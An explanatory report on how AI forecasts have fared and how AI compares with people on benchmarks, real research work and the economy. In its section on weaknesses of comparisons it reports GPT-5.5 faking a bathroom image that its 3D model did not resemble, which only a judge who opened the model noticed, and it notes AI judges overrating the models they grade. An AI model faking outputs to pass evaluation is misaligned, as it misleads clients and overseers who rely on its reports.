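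OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the expected pace when measured against the forecasters' corrected curve, and at 0.66 times when measured against the curve they published in April 2025, which contained an error.

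A score below 1 is also less damning than it sounds. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team accepted a lower chance of being right in return for a detailed story, and that the timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), predicted at least two events too late. It put American limits on chip exports in 2024 and an AI victory at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write the scenario. The 2021 essay also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not come.

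Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the past 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders mostly overestimated it. Things the leaders promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

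Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing the hype. But when he joined a forecasting panel that August, he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated range, and in the other two he greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

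One of his explanations is that he misread how scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, as does going from 10% to 20%. A steady trend therefore looks slow at the bottom of the scale and fast in the middle.

Forecasts about famous open problems in mathematics missed by the most. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions with a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, though for that question AI only had to give substantial help. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026. If mathematicians confirm it, which could take years, the median researcher's forecast was about 28 years too late. Other forecasts were too optimistic.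 *2025 in AI predictions* includes a commentator who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve such a problem during 2025.

Todd is right about the direction of the recent errors, but his evidence is narrower than the number of forecasts suggests. Scores in programming and mathematics tend to rise together, and revenue partly follows them, so the errors may be closer to one big surprise than to a dozen small ones. The period is also short, and progress during it was unusually fast.

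### Who picks the predictions, and who marks them

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, reaches nearly the opposite verdict. Only one of its five settled predictions came true, that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad. But the site collects the "loudest" public predictions, which tend to come from bold forecasters, so its result is compatible with Todd's finding that typical forecasters predicted slower progress than occurred.

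The site marks as wrong a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer. Amodei's prediction was wrong for the industry but, if his colleague is right, close for Anthropic. The site also marks as wrong Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The AI Futures Project made a similar prediction, that coding agents would start to function more like employees that year, but graded itself "fairly accurate".

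Even honest self-grading can cause problems. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, scored his own early forecasts. He had never defined "impressive", so he marked "impressive transfer learning" as false only after asking experts. He also got credit for being 95% sure that human-level AI would not arrive in the period, a forecast he called a "freebie". Enough easy questions can make any forecaster look good. Some predictions cannot be marked yet. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong objected that nobody can confirm that a model is "aligned", meaning that it reliably has the goals its developers intended, before something goes wrong.

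*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* responds to an analysis that gave Metaculus users a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, barely better than answering 50% every time. That analysis used only a small subset of the questions. Across all 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones, the users clearly beat simple baselines. Coefficient Giving (2023) mentions a 2021 review that found weak signs that Metaculus forecasts overestimated the speed of AI progress, so the tendency to underestimate it may not be much older than ChatGPT.

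### Effects on jobs and output

Cautious forecasts have been more accurate about the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he reports that there has been none. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania considers the prediction that AI would improve very quickly clearly correct, but he is still waiting for it to transform the world. Hinton's mistake about radiologists shows one way AI can improve without having the expected effect. He was partly right about AI's ability to read scans but wrong about what hospitals would do once reading them became cheaper.

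Company revenue is an exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. Customers evidently find AI worth paying for, but a company can spend heavily on it without producing more or employing fewer people. Observer argues that damage to entry-level jobs has come sooner than *AI 2027* implied, citing 5.7% unemployment among recent American graduates at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. Those figures alone don't show whether AI caused the difference or the job market for new graduates was weak for other reasons.

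Predicting how AI will affect employment requires predicting how employers and customers will respond, as well as whether AI will be able to do the work.

### Dates decades away

Nobody has a track record on forecasts like 2042 for HLMI or 2098 for full automation. The nearest thing to one is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computation training an AGI would take, using several biological comparisons such as the computing capacity of the brain, and then when developers could afford it. Her central estimate was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says her assumptions held up impressively but her date was about twenty years too late.

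That verdict comes from comparing her forecast with newer ones, since AGI as she defines it has not arrived. It does show that a forecaster can be right about the method and still miss by a decade because of one growth rate. Developers who need a million times more effective compute to build AGI will have it in 20 years if the amount doubles annually, and in ten if it quadruples.

Recent forecasting errors varied by task, so applying the same correction to every date would be unreliable. The 2024 survey put even odds of HLMI 18 years away, and dividing that by 1.5 would move the date from 2042 to about 2036. But HLMI requires both mathematics, which AI mastered decades earlier than forecast, and laundry, which took longer than forecast. The recent record is a reason to expect AI to do better on software and mathematics tests over the next year or two than cautious forecasters think. It gives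 little guidance on physical work, where researchers have more often been too optimistic.

No one can yet tell from short-range results who the best long-range forecasters are. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including those from AI. Individual participants also did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, though many of the questions were about things that change slowly. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%.

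## Tests that set AI against people

Surveys and trend lines are indirect evidence about when machines might surpass people. Some tests compare machines and people directly by scoring both on the same tasks. The results depend heavily on which people took part, and several well-known tests have no human score.

### Mathematics, puzzles and computer use

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from specialists. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) gives 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI system had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

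No mathematician has a score on the whole of Tier 4. The nearest comparison is a 2025 contest that Epoch described in *Is AI already superhuman on FrontierMath?* About 40 mathematicians and students, in eight teams with internet access, spent four and a half hours on 23 problems from the rest of FrontierMath. The teams averaged 19%, and o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored about 22%. Specialists given weeks would have done better. But nobody specialises in every branch of mathematics, so Astra almost certainly solves a wider range of such problems than any individual.

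Humanity's Last Exam has no human score either. Experts wrote its 2,500 questions on mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and the organisers kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. In October 2026 Scale Labs, which publishes rankings of AI models, listed a top score of 60.6% on the Diamond version, a refined set of 1,000 questions. A model with that score can answer more of the exam than any one person could, but it may be weaker in each subject than the expert who wrote the question.

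ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the aim. People can solve all the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, it scored each level by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the model took, then squaring the result. A model that took twice as many actions as the baseline earned 25% for the level. The best model scored 0.5%.

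On 3 September ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores came from different harnesses (the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves). ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to control how much of a long game's history stays in the model's context, which is the record of the game available to the model.

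ARC Prize treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure, which is sensible for ranking models. The higher score is still a fair measure of whether a machine can match people at these games, because people also choose what to remember. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize reports in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. But Astra loses more than a third of its score when different software is used around it, so it is less adaptable than its 99.9% score suggests.

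Tests of computer use are closer to office work. OSWorld has 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, and a program checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks completed about 72% of them. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version, OpenAI reports 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Both scores are slightly higher than the students', though the students took the original version. OpenAI's later description of Astra as ["the world's best computer use model"] compares it with other models, not with people.

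### Persuasion, forecasting and housework

Francesco Salvi and colleagues published an experiment in 2025 in which 900 people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed. Those debaters were ordinary participants, but *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with experts. It found that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These are strong results against a demanding comparison group, but they measure changes in opinion and behaviour, and a persuasive argument can be false.

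Forecasting is harder to judge because the outcomes aren't known until later. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI and people on questions about future events. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101 (lower is better). The model had already outperformed the typical member of the public. If the trend continued, AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

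Robots are much further behind. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* reports a success rate of only about 12% on household tasks, nearly all of which a healthy adult could do. In November Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, introduced a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practises ten household and industrial tasks five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in new rooms with new lighting. The test can show whether a model learns a physical skill or memorises a room, but success in a simulation would not prove that a robot could do the same in a real kitchen.

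### GDPval

Exam questions and games are poor tests of whether AI can do a job. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to test AI on paid work. The researchers chose 44 mainly digital occupations with large total wages from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, a technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone and loudspeaker. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

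For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The main score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in 2025, at 47.6%. OpenAI has since reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Because ties count in the AI's favour, work of equal quality would score slightly above 50%. If 14% of comparisons were ties, for example, it would score 57%. GPT-5.5 scores well above that, so graders usually prefer its work to an experienced professional's or rate the two as equal. But two graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and some could probably guess which work came from a machine, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

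Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time the models would save. Suppose a professional asks a model for the work, checks it, and does the whole task personally if it is not good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the time spent checking, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time a person needs to do the task. People needed 404 minutes on average, and checking took 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so T is about 360 minutes. A model 90 times as fast as a person therefore made the work only 1.12 times as fast.

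If the win rate were 85% and the other values stayed the same, the gain would be 2.3 times. Even if the AI's work were always good enough, checking it would limit the gain to about 3.6 times. HLMI requires machines to work unaided, so a model whose work still needs a professional's inspection would not meet the definition, whatever its win rate.

Newer GDPval results often don't compare AI with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but rates models against one another on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1,600. The 266-point difference means that Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model. These ratings don't measure how often Opus 5.5 would beat a professional.

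### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built a much harder test from freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork who sold samples of their past work. Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the freelancer received, and the finished work. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, games and musical arrangements. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less.

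Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Evaluators agreed 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent at launch, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mainly at cheaper work. Evaluators judged 46% of AI deliverables to be of poor quality and 36% incomplete. Failures included corrupted files and an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes.

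Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By late October, Scale Labs reported scores of 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.92% for Claude Fable 5.1. The top two both fail nearly four projects in five, and their scores differ by the equivalent of one project out of 240. Sampling error on each score is about five percentage points either way, so their order means little.

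### Why the two tests disagree

The same models look close to professional standard on GDPval and nearly useless on the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Professionals wrote them from experience | Freelancers had completed most of them for clients |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
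| Success | Graders prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | A client would accept it as at least as good |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% or less |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The type of work seems to explain more of the difference between the tests than project length does. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, thought length was part of the reason, along with the models' weakness at work involving images and sound. But the Center for AI Safety has since found that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as human completion time rises, so METR's method of measuring a time horizon does not work there. On GDPval, success does fall with length.

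Whole projects also give an AI more chances to fail. A client who orders a 3D model of some earbuds and five matching animations needs all six to be usable. If a project had ten parts and an agent had an independent 85% chance of getting each one right, it would complete the project only about 20% of the time. A grader comparing two reports can overlook a weak paragraph, but a client may reject a set of drawings because the house changes shape between them.

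The human side of the comparison also differs, because freelancers chose which old projects to sell and probably didn't offer their failures. Nobody has measured how often a second freelancer would match the first, so the human score on the same scale could be well below 100%.

Neither test covers a representative sample of digital work. The Remote Labor Index requires output that evaluators can inspect in a web browser, so it leaves out back-end programming, which AI is unusually good at. GDPval mostly leaves out the confusion of a real office, because its instructions contain nearly everything the worker needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble identifying what was relevant.

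A third test, APEX-Agents, deals with some of that confusion. Its 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law hide the useful files among duplicates and unrelated projects. According to Brand and Burnham, the best model scored 30% in February 2026, when the top scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index were 74% and 4%. They conclude that even very high scores on all three would show that workers could delegate many tasks, not that AI could take over whole jobs. GDPval's 84.9% is best understood as measuring performance on well-specified documents, and the Remote Labor Index's 21.25% as measuring performance on complete, mostly visual projects.

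### What weakens the comparisons

Faulty test items can make AI look worse than it is, and items whose answers models have already seen make it look better. When Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems. Some of the low early scores may therefore have come from bad problems, and comparing 5% on the old set with 97.6% on the new one exaggerates the improvement. In February OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. It found that at least 59% had checks that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the test's problems in training.

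Web access can also reveal answers. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks assume a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. The Remote Labor Index keeps most of its projects private and blocks websites that contain known answers.

Human graders are slow and expensive, so tests increasingly use AI judges, which can overrate the models they grade. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its results matched human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D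 model did not resemble, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice the mismatch.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, uses an AI judge for its GDPval comparisons. As a check, it reports that three judge models agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time. This shows some consistency, but judges with the same blind spots would also agree, so the check cannot replace a comparison with human experts.

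AI systems often get more attempts than people. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. The extra attempts help when a program can identify the correct answer, as it can for many coding problems, but they help much less with a legal memo. GDPval's main results are fair in this respect because OpenAI averaged three attempts by each model instead of taking the best. On the Remote Labor Index, agents now have up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticises drafts. This seems reasonable because freelancers can also revise their work, but it makes the newest scores hard to compare with those from 2025, when agents had an hour.

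Pooling results helps people as well. In Epoch's mathematics contest, the average team solved 19% of the problems, while all the teams combined solved 35%. The small model scored between the two, so whether AI or people won depends on which human score is used.

The result depends just as much on which people AI is compared with. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, experts with PhDs score 65%, while skilled people from other fields score 34% even with access to the web, according to Artificial Analysis. A model that scored 50% would do better than the people from other fields but worse than the experts. GDPval's professionals are a more relevant comparison for judging HLMI than OSWorld's students.

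Average scores also don't show how reliable a system is. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time will get through five in a row only 59% of the time. Some errors also matter far more than others. Professionals who reviewed GPT-5's losing work on GDPval rated most of it usable or even better than the human version, but about 3% of their ratings were "catastrophic", for example because the work gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues left the cost of such mistakes out of their estimates of savings. They also did not have the losing human work rated this way, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 made more catastrophic mistakes than the people it was compared with.

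### Uneven ability

Researchers often call AI's abilities "jagged" because they are usually more uneven than a person's. A human expert who can produce a complex illustration can normally do simpler related jobs. Current agents can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a professional hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe music or playtest a game in real time. Fable 5 designed a much better engagement ring than earlier models did, but the Center for AI Safety still considered the ring's prongs unprofessional.

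In Scale Labs' rankings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon solves 99.2% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Pro V2. It also has the highest score on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of intuitive reasoning about pictures and video, but that score is only 55.4%. The two percentages are not on a common scale, but they show that a model's ability to program is a poor guide to its ability to interpret a scene.

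Many of the failures share a cause. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often could not check their own work, especially when checking meant watching a video or moving around a 3D model. Better prompting can fix part of this. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to convert its documents into images and inspect them, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate on GDPval rose by five percentage points. Some apparent gaps in ability therefore occur because a model doesn't use an ability it already has, and developers can fix these without building a more capable model.

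### Whether the gaps are closing

Developers keep replacing the tests that AI has mastered, so people can seem to keep the same lead even as AI improves. AI scored close to zero at first on both Tier 4 of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. Although a sceptic could argue that each new test reveals a weakness the old one missed, these weaknesses lasted only 14 months and six months respectively, and the models kept their earlier abilities.

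Tests with fixed tasks better show whether the gap between AI and people is shrinking or just moving to other tasks. The projects in the Remote Labor Index have not changed since October 2025, and the best score rose from 2.5% to 21.25% in a year, a tenfold increase when measured as odds. Another increase of the same size would bring the score to about 74% by the autumn of 2027. This forecast is uncertain because part of the first year's gain came from better software and longer time limits, which cannot improve at that rate indefinitely. Still, the gap on these projects is clearly shrinking.

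The gap may persist in work the tests leave out. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index includes physical labour or conversations with clients, and every task in both starts from a brief written by a person. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could pass all 240 projects and still be worse than people at tutoring a student or managing a team.

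## What AI does in real work

A test can show that AI is able to do a task, but not how much more an organisation achieves by using it. AI research is a good place to measure this, because the companies that build the best models can use them first and have a strong incentive to.

### AI research inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its model Claude. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less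 than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Rating errors probably can't explain such a large rise in six months, unless the method changed. But the index measures who did the work but not whether it was worth doing. If Claude makes experiments so easy to run that staff run hundreds they would once have skipped, its share could rise even though people do as much as before.

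In November, METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, Infobae reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and that fully autonomous contributions were still minor.

Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Early in November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not contribute to the report or see the unredacted version.

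Cotra may be right, but the public figures aren't enough to tell. METR's range includes values well below two. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because much of the acceleration appears only in unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but Anthropic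 was also about to sell shares to the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their models.

Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect on their own work. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is more consistent with a doubling of progress than it seems because, as Cotra points out, better algorithms and more training compute both contribute to progress. If they had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root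 of labour, so tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times as much labour, which she raises to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first.

This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for 70% and experiments for 30%, the result would fall from nine to about five. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought. In a review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

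### Research without a person in charge

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents can do when nobody directs them. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that the kind of data a model for tables receives has changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 for model use and further credits for computer chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

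The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors', then dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain the failure.

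Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, were known for arguing that AI will change the world slowly. However, the graders' criticisms were specific, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on one of the questions. The experiment is good evidence about the models of mid-2026, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out later.

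These results are compatible with faster progress at Anthropic, where people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Kirgis and colleagues also say that nobody knows how much AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising a known score. If it depends mostly on raising known scores, agents could speed it up considerably even if they can't write a publishable paper.

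### OpenAI's mathematics

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have used an unreleased model to solve the Millennium Prize problem of whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by the same model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). They include a result about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function cannot lie. This function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

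Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. This makes a faulty argument unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and that the result is new and worth having. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. On 24 October, Todd wrote that the Navier–Stokes solution still had no formal validation.

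If most of the manuscripts prove correct, they will be stronger evidence of AI's ability than any exam, because nobody had the answers beforehand. They still would not contradict the result of Kirgis and colleagues, because an open problem in mathematics comes with a precise question and a way to tell whether a proof is correct, while the agents working on AI research had to decide what evidence would answer their question.

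### Software

Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on 246 tasks in established open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

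The trial used models that are now far out of date, and its participants knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from AI. It still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI has made them faster, which is a good reason to distrust the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the programmers in METR's follow-up study withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, which suggests AI had become more useful. On the tasks they did submit, programmers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. The withheld tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so the true gain was likely larger.

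Using AI to finish a task sooner can also create work later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, 2025) compares open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that did not. The adopters wrote much more code at first, but this gain faded. Their code remained more complex and continued to trigger more automatic warnings, which the paper identifies as a major cause of the later slowdown.

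Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang tracked AI's effect from the writing of code to the use of the finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of new software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra activity may be code that programmers throw away, or the same work split into more steps, since agents save their changes often. Measures of activity are therefore poor evidence of what AI produces. The same caution applies to Anthropic's claim in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

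### The wider economy

Most American firms still don't report using AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) found that the share reporting AI use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question. Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

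A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or agents run its whole billing department, so these figures are a poor measure of how much work AI does. By Todd's narrower measure, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than most forecasters expected but too little to have much effect on total output.

The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers. The gap was 13% in the first version of the study, a year earlier.

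AI could plausibly cause this decline, because beginners often do the well-defined tasks that AI does best, while older colleagues rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. The first version of the study also found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it.

However, many exposed jobs are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. The researchers compared workers within the same firms, which rules out explanations that affect everyone at a firm equally, but not the possibility that firms cut junior programmers first when money is short. The timing also casts doubt on AI as the main cause, since the decline began in late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared and could do little of a junior programmer's job. AI has since become a more convincing explanation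 for the widening gap. Some employers may also be hiring fewer beginners because they expect AI to improve, in which case jobs would disappear before AI could do them.

### Delay or missing ability

AI may have small effects because organisations are slow to use what it can already do, or because it cannot yet do the parts of a job that matter. Only the second explanation would be evidence against HLMI, because HLMI does not depend on adoption.

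Human review is one source of delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. The company describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a fraction *p* of a project *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

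1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI does it eight times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.5 times as fast. Even if the coding were instant, the project would go only 1.7 times as fast.

Integration takes time too. An agent can't process a hospital's bills until someone connects it to the hospital's records and decides who fixes its mistakes. The law can require a licensed person to sign a prescription or building plan, however good the AI's work is. Demand can also limit the benefit, because people have limited time for new apps. That could explain why Demirer and colleagues found no matching rise in downloads, even if the new software was good.

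A researcher could follow firms using a single model for a year or two to learn whether slow adoption or the model's missing abilities limit their results. If results improve steadily as the firms reorganise, they had been slow to use the model, but if results improve only after a switch to a better model, the old one lacked something they needed. Companies rarely keep a model that long, but some could keep one team on the old version for comparison.

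Another approach is to remove the obstacles and see whether AI succeeds. Kirgis and colleagues nearly did this. Their agents needed nobody's permission, faced no regulator and had money to spare, but still failed, which suggests that they lacked the ability. Data from ordinary use suggest the same for longer tasks. Anthropic's *Economic Research* finds that Claude succeeds at most of the tasks people give it, but less often at those that would take a person longer.

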